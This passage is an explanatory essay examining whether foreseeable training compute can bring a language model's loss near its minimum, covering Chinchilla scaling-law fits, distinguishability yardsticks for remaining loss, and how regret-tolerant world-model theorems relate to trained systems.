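# Can any foreseeable compute budget bring a language model's loss close to its minimum?

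## What reducible loss is and why some arguments need it near zero

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives higher probability to what came next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. As training runs have grown, loss has fallen along a regular curve, steeply at first and then more slowly, toward a minimum that more training of the same kind cannot lower.

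The distance to that floor matters for some arguments in AI safety and the theory of agents. According to these arguments, a trained system must have some property, such as an internal model of its surroundings, because any system with the best possible performance must have it. Real training runs end short of the best possible performance. If a foreseeable amount of computing could close nearly all of the gap, the arguments may describe systems that people will build. Otherwise, anyone who applies them to real systems needs some further reason to do so.

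### Cross-entropy and its two parts

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability q to the token that actually follows, the loss at that position is −ln q. The loss is 0 when q is 1, about 0.69 when q is 1/2, and about 4.6 when q is 1/100. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The cross-entropy loss is the average loss per token over a large body of text.

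This average cannot reach zero because the context does not fully determine the next word. Suppose that after "The train was" the next word is "late" in 80% of cases and "early" in 20%, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. A model that outputs exactly 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats. This is the entropy of the next word, the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. A model that outputs 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.592 nats. The excess of 0.092 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra average loss from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

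| Model's probability for "late" | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5919 | 0.5004 | 0.0915 |
| 0.70 | 0.5261 | 0.5004 | 0.0257 |
| 0.78 | 0.5016 | 0.5004 | 0.0012 |
| 0.80 | 0.5004 | 0.5004 | 0 |

Near the truth, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the error. If the true probability is 0.80, moving the prediction from 0.60 to 0.78 makes the error ten times smaller and the divergence about 77 times smaller. A tenfold cut in the divergence makes the error only about three times smaller.

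The same split holds for whole texts. Write P for the true probabilities of the next token Y given the context X, and Q for the model's. Then

L = H(Y|X) + average over contexts of KL(P ‖ Q),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of the next token once the context is known. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this as an exact identity for any model. The entropy term depends only on the text, so training can lower only the KL term, and that term is zero only if the two distributions are the same, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) spells out. The floor does depend on how much context the model takes in. A longer context can lower the entropy of the next token and never raises it, so a floor belongs to a particular body of text, a particular way of cutting it into tokens and a particular context length.

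### The fitted scaling law

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so nobody can calculate its entropy directly. Researchers estimate it by training many models and extrapolating their losses. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a constant plus a power law to the losses of models of images, video and mathematics. They called the constant the irreducible loss, which they read as an estimate of the data's entropy, and the power law the reducible loss, which they read as an estimate of the KL divergence.

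Treating the fitted floor as the data's true entropy assumes, as Henighan and colleagues stated, that a transformer (the network design they used and that most language models share) could reproduce the data distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size and compute. If it could not, the fitted floor is above the true entropy, and a model whose loss reached the floor would still make errors that further scaling could not remove. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy even from the largest models of 2020.

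An estimate came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
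- E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the "entropy of natural text"; their fit put it at 1.69 nats per token.
- A/N^α is the loss due to finite size. Even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor, and the positive constants A and α set by how much and how fast the shortfall shrinks.
- B/D^β is the loss due to finite training: a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. B and β play the same part here as A and α do for size.

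Because the terms add, growing the model without adding data can only lower the loss toward E + B/D^β, so approaching E requires both a larger model and more data.

More parameters and more training tokens both require more compute. Training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about 6. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this rule against a detailed count for six model sizes and found that the two agreed within about 10%.

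With C fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. A training run is compute-optimal if it divides its budget between N and D so as to reach the lowest loss. To find the division, put D = C/(6N) into the law and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. At the optimum

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

so the two shortfalls stay in a fixed proportion as budgets grow. The best N then rises as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra and shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute when α and β are nearly equal, as fits have tended to find. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

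Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute used for Gopher, a model four times as large trained on far less text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers deliberately depart from the rule and train a smaller model on many more tokens, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model ends with a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved, so the compute-optimal curve is the favourable case for a given training method.

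Putting the best N and D back into the law makes both shortfalls fall at the same rate and leaves compute as the only variable:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β).

K is a positive constant built from A, B, α and β. The compute exponent κ is smaller than either α or β, and about half of each when they are equal, because the compute budget has to cover both model size and data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, rearranges the formula to show that the compute needed to reach a loss L grows as (L − E)^(−1/κ). Dividing the reducible loss by r multiplies the compute by r^(1/κ). A tenfold cut would take 100 times the compute if κ were one half, and 10 billion times if κ were one tenth. Measured values are much closer to one tenth.

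Any answer about the floor uses the curve well outside the range of the models it was fitted to, which is reason for caution. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in their own results at high compute budgets. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the fitted law on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The law is still the standard tool for this question, but an answer that depends on a factor of two in compute would not be very reliable.

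### Arguments from the best possible performer

An optimality-based argument attributes a property to a trained system because any system with the best possible performance, or nearly the best, must have it. Such arguments are appealing because they don't require looking inside the network, only knowing what task it performs and that it performs it well.

The good regulator theorem, from cybernetics, is a well-known case. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that responds to each state with an action R, and an outcome Z determined by S and R together. With a thermostat, S is the outside temperature, R is the heating or cooling, and Z is the room temperature. They assumed that the regulator has full information about S, and they counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is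 as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as it can be. They concluded that the simplest regulator to achieve this picks its action from the state by a fixed rule, R = h(S), and in that sense is a model of the system. The proof is by contradiction and relies on the regulator being optimal. If the regulator sometimes brought about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, shifting probability toward whichever of the two was already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been at the minimum.

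A numerical example shows why that step matters. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a tutorial on LessWrong, sets up three equally likely states, three actions and three outcomes. If a regulator tosses a coin to choose between two actions in one of the states, it produces the same outcome five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Replacing the coin toss with the right fixed action reduces the entropy to zero. The theorem applies to this zero-entropy regulator. For the regulator that tosses a coin, the proof shows only that a better one exists, and the same would be true of a regulator at 0.01 bits.

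There is also a dispute about what the theorem shows when its conditions hold. As the tutorial points out, a regulator that takes the same action in every state also satisfies R = h(S), and few people would call that a model. Conant and Ashby themselves allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the result characterises behaviour but does not determine internal structure. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial-life research has produced many systems that do their tasks without any apparent model, which suggests to them that the 1970 theorem does not easily extend beyond its narrow setting.

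John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a research programme to find better results of this type, which he calls selection theorems. *Understanding Selection Theorems* describes them as results about what the optima look like for a particular class of environments. They assume a process that favours better performers, such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition, and describe the agents it produces, such as what sort of goals they have or whether they carry a model of the world. Coherence theorems are the usual example. In these theorems, a strategy is optimal if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some, and an agent with an optimal strategy acts as though it were maximising expected utility. The theorems don't cover an agent that wastes even a little, and the claim that selection will eventually remove the waste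 is a separate assumption.

Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. The regulator receives data about a system and stores a summary before learning which of many games it has to play. Suppose that it plays every game optimally, that its summary holds no more information than this requires, and that the games are varied enough for any two different beliefs about the system to call for different play in at least one of them. Then the summary must carry exactly the information in the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would give to the system's states after seeing the data. That is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. But the result requires optimal play in every game. A regulator that tolerates a small loss in one rare game can merge two beliefs that call for different play only in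 that game, and its summary then holds less information than the posterior.

### From the theorems to trained systems

A language model's environment is text, and its loss is the pressure toward better performance. At zero KL divergence, the model's probabilities are right in every context that occurs, so its output must reflect every feature of a text that helps predict what comes next, however unusual. Above zero, the model can make errors in rare contexts that barely raise its average loss. For example, if a type of passage supplies one token in a million, an extra 5 nats of loss on each of those tokens would add only 0.000005 nats to the average.

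Training produces systems whose loss is some distance above the minimum, which raises the question of whether these arguments describe systems that anyone can build. We examine this in seven steps, first for next-token prediction and then for other kinds of training.

1. Set a target for the remaining loss. Three examples cover a wide range: a tenth of the reducible loss of a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of it, and a loss so small that an ideal judge would need about 100,000 tokens to tell the model's text from the real thing with 90% confidence.
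2. Work out from the fitted law how much training compute and how many tokens the target requires.
3. Convert the compute into energy, chips, money and years.
4. Compare the result with published projections of the largest training runs up to 2030.
5. For targets beyond those projections, compare it with what the economy, the energy supply and physics allow later.
6. Correct for better algorithms, which reach the same loss with less compute.
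7. Consider reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and tasks small enough that the optimum may be within reach.

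## Setting the target: how small the remaining loss must be

Whether a loss is near its minimum depends on the tolerance we choose. There are also several ways to measure the remaining distance, and the same model can look close to the minimum by one and far from it by another.

### Three yardsticks

The tenfold and hundredfold targets start from a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the scaling law gives a loss of about 1.775 nats per token for this run. The floor is 1.69, so the reducible loss is about 0.085. Other fits of the same law would change this number, so it is only an illustration.

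One measure is the share of the total loss that is still reducible, though this depends on the text as well as the model. The share is 4.8% for this run and was about 13% for Chinchilla, which used about 1/850 of the compute. This run would therefore meet a target of "within 5% of the best possible loss". But the total includes the floor, which is set by the text. If a developer mixed random passwords into the text, the floor would rise and the reducible share would fall, even though the model had learnt nothing new.

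Another measure divides a model's reducible loss by that of a reference run. The reference run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is at 100% by definition, so it counts as having made no progress. The ratio suits a power law, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors matter.

The absolute gap in nats per token does have a direct meaning, because it sets how fast evidence builds up that a text is not the real thing. A gap of 0.085 nats looks tiny. Yet a reader who knew the true probabilities would need only about 21 tokens, roughly a sentence, to tell the model's text from real text with 90% confidence. (The figure does depend on the tokeniser. Longer tokens mean a larger gap per token, even if the gap per page stays the same.)

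Depending on the measure, the same run is therefore 95% of the way to the minimum, is nowhere near it, or produces text that can be recognised as a model's within a sentence. The absolute gap is the most useful of the three measures for arguments about what a near-perfect predictor must contain, and its link to evidence makes it interpretable.

### How many tokens give a model away

Barnett and Besiroglu worked out this link in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), as part of an AI forecasting method they call the Direct Approach. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and decides whether it came from the real source or from the model. The ideal judge knows the exact probabilities that the source and the model each assign to every token. The judge starts at even odds, updates after each token, and stops on reaching a chosen level of confidence in either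 answer. This procedure is a sequential probability ratio test, which dates back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

Suppose the text is real. If the next token's true probability was p and the model gave it q, the judge's log odds in favour of "real" rise by ln(p/q). This change is negative when the model gave the token more than its true probability. The average change per token is the KL divergence, so after k tokens the log odds have risen by an average of k times that amount.

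In the late-train example, the model's probability for "late" is 60% and the true probability is 80%. The judge gets +0.288 nats each time the word is "late" and −0.693 each time it is "early". The average is 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693, or about 0.092 nats, the same divergence as before.

To reach 90% confidence, the odds must get to 9 to 1, which is ln 9 = 2.197 in log odds. A judge who stops there is right nine times in ten. So the log odds end at +2.197 in nine cases and at −2.197 in the tenth, and the average at stopping is

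0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758.

Wald showed that the average total equals the average number of steps times the average step, even when the evidence itself decides when to stop. Dividing gives

expected tokens ≈ 1.76 / (gap in nats per token).

For the train, the formula gives about 19 observations to catch the 60% model and about 1,500 to catch a model that predicts 78%. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.50, so the judge needs about 2.6 times as many tokens. The formula ignores how far the last token pushes the odds past the threshold, but this hardly matters when each token adds little.

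Words in a real text depend on one another, so Barnett and Besiroglu extend the derivation by treating language as a stationary ergodic process, roughly one whose statistics stay the same throughout and show up in any sufficiently long sample. The average evidence per token then still converges to the KL divergence as the text gets longer. They acknowledge that natural language does not strictly meet this condition.

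How fast a judge gathers evidence also depends on which text the judge reads. Training loss measures the divergence on real text, KL(P ‖ Q). A judge who reads the model's own output gathers evidence at the rate KL(Q ‖ P). The two rates are nearly equal when the model is close to the true distribution in every context, but they can differ a lot when it is not.

### The example targets, and a human judge

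Under the long-document target, the ideal judge reads 100,000 tokens, which is about 75,000 words or the length of a book. The gap must then be 1.76/100,000, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token. Unlike the tenfold and hundredfold targets, this one does not depend on the choice of starting run.

Because no person is an ideal judge, Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence that a human takes from each token by a "slowdown" factor. A human with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. Someone who noticed only one in 50 of the available clues would need the same number on average. Their estimate of the factor ranges from 9.85 at the 15th percentile to 289 at the 85th. Epoch AI, the research organisation where both worked, gave a median of 53.1 in a later version of the forecast.

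| Reducible loss | Nats per token | Share of total loss | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a human judge (slowdown 53.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.085 | 4.8% | 21 | 1,100 |
| Tenfold target | 0.0085 | 0.5% | 210 | 11,000 |
| Hundredfold target | 0.00085 | 0.05% | 2,100 | 110,000 |
| Long-document target | 0.000018 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 5.3 million |

The long-document target requires cutting the remaining loss from the same run by a factor of nearly 5,000. A human judge with the median slowdown would already struggle with a book-length text from a model that met the hundredfold target.

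The slowdown factor is uncertain, however. It comes from a poll of Epoch staff, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in its model because it lacks reliable data on how fast trained people can spot machine text. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure it, in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and signal when they were 90% sure of its origin, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Until someone runs it at scale, the tolerated gap is uncertain by the same factor of about 30 that separates the two percentiles. The gap at which a human judge would need 100,000 tokens could be anywhere from 0.00017 to 0.005 nats.

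The length of text that matters is also a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu put k, the number of tokens over which a human judge should fail to tell the difference, between 3,129 and 141,714 (again the 15th and 85th percentiles). Epoch AI later used an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000, based on the length of a scientific paper, which averages about 5,600 tokens. If a judge at the median slowdown needs a whole paper of that length to tell the difference, the gap is 0.017 nats, only five times smaller than the starting run's. The long-document target is about a thousand times stricter. It is meant for arguments about near-optimal systems, where human inattention is irrelevant.

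### Why this gives an upper bound on competence

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to estimate the compute needed for AI that could automate work such as scientific research. They assumed that indistinguishability implies competence. If no judge can tell a model's papers from those of scientists, the model's papers must be about as good, because a judge could use any consistent defect to tell them apart.

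A system can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human. For example, a program can play Go very well in a style that nobody would mistake for a human's. A developer may therefore be able to build a competent system with less compute than it takes to train one to copy people almost perfectly, so the compute for indistinguishability is at most an upper bound on the compute for competence. Epoch AI calls it a soft upper bound and guesses that it is no more than a few orders of magnitude too high. To correct for this, its forecast multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between the requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

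This slack helps in forecasting competence, because a model can be very useful even when an ideal judge could identify text as the model's within a few hundred tokens. It doesn't help an argument based on optimal next-token prediction, which needs either a very small gap or a theorem that holds despite a large one.

### Theorems that tolerate some regret

Two recent theorems assume only that an agent's regret stays below a bound, rather than that the agent is optimal. They also reach a more substantial conclusion than the good regulator theorem, because they show how to recover from the agent's behaviour a set of probabilities that describes how its environment works.

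In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally linked variables. A causal model of this environment states which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it predicts the effects of interventions. The agent faces many versions of the environment, each altered by an intervention on one or more variables, such as fixing a variable at some value, and it knows what has changed. If its expected utility stays within δ of the best achievable in every altered version, including random mixtures of them, then for almost all environments an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. The error in the model's probabilities is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

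The reconstruction is inexact because it infers how much better one decision is than another from the choices of an imperfect agent. Suppose an observer wants to know how much better decision B is than decision A after some change. The observer can offer the agent a gamble. With probability q that change happens, and otherwise a reference change happens after which A is clearly better. As q rises, the agent at some point switches from A to B. Say that utility runs from 0 to 1, that A is better by 0.5 in the reference case, and that B is better by 0.3 in the case of interest. An optimal agent switches when 0.5(1 − q) = 0.3q, at q = 0.625, and the observer can calculate the 0.3 from this. An agent with regret up to 0.01 may switch anywhere between 0.6125 and 0.6375, so the observer's estimate falls between 0.284 and 0.316, an error of up to about 0.016.

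Converting this into an error in a variable's probability means dividing it by how much the variable matters to the choice. If the advantage of one decision over the other changes by 0.2 depending on the variable's value, an error of 0.016 becomes an error of up to 0.08 in the variable's probability. If the advantage changes by only 0.02, the error can reach 0.8, and we can infer almost nothing about the variable from the agent's behaviour. The reconstructed model can also miss causal links whose effects are about as small as δ, but the method never adds a link that does not exist.

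The reconstruction can still work when regret is larger. Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, and tested whether the reconstruction could tell which variable caused the other. With regret bounded at 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, it found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These environments were about as small as possible. The theorem's requirement that the agent cope with every local change to every variable is more demanding than its limit on regret. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as classification, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further.

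Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents that do act on their environment. The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. Goals consist of up to n sub-goals in order, and the authors call n the goal depth. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, so δ = 0.5 means that it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent would. An observer can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

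√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof extracts P from a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with a probability the observer does not know. The robot must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times in 50 pulls or that it opens more than r times in 50 pulls. Its first action shows which goal it chose. If the door opens 30% of the time, an optimal robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 15, so the observer estimates the probability as 15/50, or 0.30. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 14, 15 or 16, which puts the estimate between 0.28 and 0.32. Fifty pulls count as a goal depth of 101.

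The general bound is looser than this example because it must hold in every case. For a transition with P = 0.5, it gives the following.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.316 | 0.707 |
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Reducing the shortfall δ from 10% to zero hardly changes the error, while increasing the depth n a hundredfold cuts it by a factor of ten. When δ is small and n is large, a sharper bound applies, with one term proportional to δ/√n and another to 1/n. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with 10,000 steps must still encode transition probabilities to within about 0.02. The theorem therefore applies even to agents far from the optimum, as long as they are passable at a very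 wide range of long tasks.

The bound is still weak for rare events. For a transition with P = 0.001, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, it permits an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could treat the transition as impossible and stay well inside the bound. Reducing the permitted error to 10% of the probability would take a depth of over 200,000. Richens and colleagues also prove that the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best for the next step.

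Real agents probably don't meet the condition. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents do not perform equally well across all goals. It therefore replaces the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition, based on goals built around that transition, and relies on a small δ over short horizons rather than a looser δ over very long ones. The resulting certificate covers only the parts of the environment that the agent handles well. This fits actual systems better but gives up the conclusion that a general agent must have a model of everything.

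### From low loss to low regret

The theorems require low regret, but scaling laws predict loss, so anyone who applies the theorems to a language model has to work out its regret from its predicted loss.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). If someone uses the model's probabilities to choose among actions whose utility lies between 0 and 1, the expected utility they calculate for each action is off by at most the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one. The chosen action can fall short of the best one by at most twice that distance, since the model may overrate the chosen action and underrate the best one. With an average gap of ε nats per token, the average regret on choices that depend on the next token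 is therefore at most √(2ε).

This bound is 0.41 for the starting run, 0.13 at the tenfold target, 0.041 at the hundredfold target and 0.006 at the long-document target. Because the bound scales with the square root of the remaining loss, cutting that loss a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold. The guarantee is weaker for choices that depend on longer stretches of text, because the gap adds up from token to token. The long-document target keeps the total variation distance below 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, while the hundredfold target allows up to 0.65. At the tenfold target the inequality gives a number above 1, which doesn't constrain the distance because it can never exceed 1.

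The inequality works in only one direction. A model's probabilities can be badly wrong and still support perfect decisions, as long as they rank the actions correctly. A small total variation distance also does not ensure a small loss, since a model that assigns zero probability to something that occasionally happens has infinite loss.

More seriously, all these figures are averages over the text the model was trained to predict. If the average gap is ε, the gap on a fraction p of the inputs can be as large as ε/p if the model is perfect on the rest. The table gives this limit in nats per token.

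| Reducible loss | On 1 input in 100 | On 1 in 10,000 | On 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.5 | 850 | 85,000 |
| Tenfold target | 0.85 | 85 | 8,500 |
| Hundredfold target | 0.085 | 8.5 | 850 |
| Long-document target | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 18 |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability has a loss of 11.5 nats. Any entry above that figure is compatible with having learned nothing about the subject. A model that meets the hundredfold target could have learned almost nothing about a subject that makes up one token in 10,000, and even a model that meets the long-document target could have learned nothing at all about a subject that makes up one token in a million. In a training set of many trillions of tokens, such a subject would still account for millions of tokens.

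The theorems of Richens and Everitt and of Richens and colleagues bound the worst case over a set of changes or goals, and that set can consist largely of situations that are rare in the training data. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. If the new situation makes certain inputs up to w times as common as in training, the average gap can grow by up to a factor of w. If it produces inputs that never occurred in training, the training loss does not limit the gap, however low it is, because those inputs have no weight in the average.

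In practice errors may be less concentrated than the arithmetic permits, because networks learn patterns that apply to both common and rare inputs. One experiment gives some support for hoping that good average performance is enough. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The observer's procedure nonetheless recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals, at the rate the theorem would predict. But the agents learnt from random exploration of a very small world, where they soon visited every part. Human text has a long tail of rare subjects, and average error is least informative about those.

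Inferring a complete world model from low training loss therefore requires an extra premise about how the network generalises. A smaller ε makes this premise easier to believe, but it is still needed for any positive ε.

### Which floor the fit finds

The figures above are based on the assumption that the fitted floor E equals the true entropy of text. Limits on a model's computation are one reason this assumption may be wrong.

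In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate what is random from what only looks random to an observer with limited computing time. Their clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. Suppose it stretches 128 random bits into a million. The true entropy of the output is 128 bits, because anyone with the seed can compute the whole string. But if the generator is secure, no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy for such a program, which they call the time-bounded entropy, is close to a million bits.

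A language model trained on these strings would level off at about 1 bit of loss per bit of data. A researcher who fitted a scaling law to the losses would find a floor there that fits very well but is almost 8,000 times the true entropy per bit. Ordinary text contains milder cases, such as checksums of files or the results of long calculations, which are determined by the preceding text but take more computation to work out than a model spends on a token. The fitted floor then describes the lowest loss that predictors of this kind can reach, and the entropy is somewhere below it.

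Missing information can also raise the minimum loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides the uncertainty that remains, given what the model can see, into two parts. Further context, such as a relevant document or a user's preferences, would resolve the first part, but no context would resolve the second. Retrieving the right document can reduce the first part without changing the model.

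The distinguishability yardstick is very sensitive to error in the fitted floor. If the true entropy is just 0.01 nats below that floor, an ideal judge could tell the output of a model that reached the floor exactly from real text after about 176 tokens. The long-document target therefore makes sense only if the judge works under the same limits as the model. The target is also far too small for anyone to measure. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the fitted floor, E, to two decimals, and the rounding alone leaves an uncertainty of 0.005 nats, nearly 300 times the target. A developer therefore could not confirm that a language model had met the target by subtracting the floor from its loss. This check is possible only in small artificial tasks, where the floor is known exactly.

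The difficulty may matter less if a theorem describes the best system within a limited class, such as all networks of a given size or all programs that run within a given time. Training would then only have to come close to the loss of the best member of that class, which may be much easier than coming close to E. In the fitted law, the best network with N parameters has a loss of E + A/N^α, so only the data term, B/D^β, would have to be small.

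In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the data term makes up about 55% of a compute-optimal run's reducible loss, so comparing the run with the best network of its size removes less than half of the gap. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still be 0.047 nats short of that network. Training a smaller model on far more data would bring it closer to the best network of its own size. The scaling law assumes that training finds the best network the data allow, or that the fitted constants account for any shortfall.

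Such a theorem could also have a different conclusion. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. A predictor with unlimited computation could simulate the rules. One with too little computation to do this does better to learn about the objects that emerge on the grid, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across it, and what happens when they meet. Each predictor would be the best in its class, but they would contain different models of the same world. Someone who argues from optimality within a class no longer needs the loss to approach E, but must show anew what the best member of that class contains.

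## How much compute and data the target requires

Under the scaling law, the reducible loss of compute-optimal runs is proportional to C^(−κ). Cutting that loss by a factor of r therefore requires r^(1/κ) times as much compute, whatever the starting loss.

### Two estimates of the exponent

The answer depends heavily on κ, and two fits to largely the same training runs give a working range for it. Hoffmann and colleagues published the original fit in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues produced the second in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) by recovering data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and refitting the same formula.

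| | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E, nats per token | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term: A, α | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| Data term: B, β | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085, 0.366 |
| Compute exponent κ | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| 1/κ | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |

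In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. On either fit, a 70-fold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss of a compute-optimal run. Cutting that loss tenfold takes a little over three halvings, and cutting it a hundredfold takes between six and seven.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a much smaller exponent, about 0.05, from fitting the total loss with a power law that has no floor. Using 0.05 in the formula above would be a mistake, because that formula describes only the reducible loss. A tenfold cut in the reducible loss would then appear to require 10²⁰ times the compute, whereas the two fits give a factor between 10^5.6 and 10^6.5.

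The exponents differ because they describe different quantities. Differentiating the law with a floor gives the slope of the total loss on a log-log chart:

slope = −κ · (L − E)/L.

The total loss thus has a local exponent equal to κ times the reducible share. On the 2022 fit, this exponent is 0.05 when about a third of the loss is reducible, which happens near 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a small run by current standards. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the reducible share is 4.8% and the local exponent is only 0.007. A power law without a floor breaks down quickly at that scale. If the total loss kept falling as C^(−0.05) from 1.775 nats, it would fall below the floor of 1.69 after only 2.7 times more compute.

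### The gap today

The starting run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP matches the largest published estimate for any training run, which is for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. No published estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. Part of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning instead of next-token prediction, so treating it all as one compute-optimal run is a simplification. This simplification matters little here, because halving the compute would raise the reducible loss by only 11% to 13%.

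On the 2022 fit, the best use of this budget is a model with about 680 billion parameters trained on 120 trillion tokens, which leaves the gap of 0.085 nats per token used so far. On the refit, the best use is a larger model, with 2.3 trillion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which leaves a gap of 0.047 nats. If either fit is right, the present gap is between 0.05 and 0.09 nats, and an ideal judge would need 21 to 37 tokens to detect it with 90% confidence.

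Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated the minimum loss by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. They measured loss per byte of text, which allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. The strongest models they tested were DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. On a sample of educational web pages, Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, compared with an extrapolated minimum of 0.593. They also tested both models on web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the text in training.

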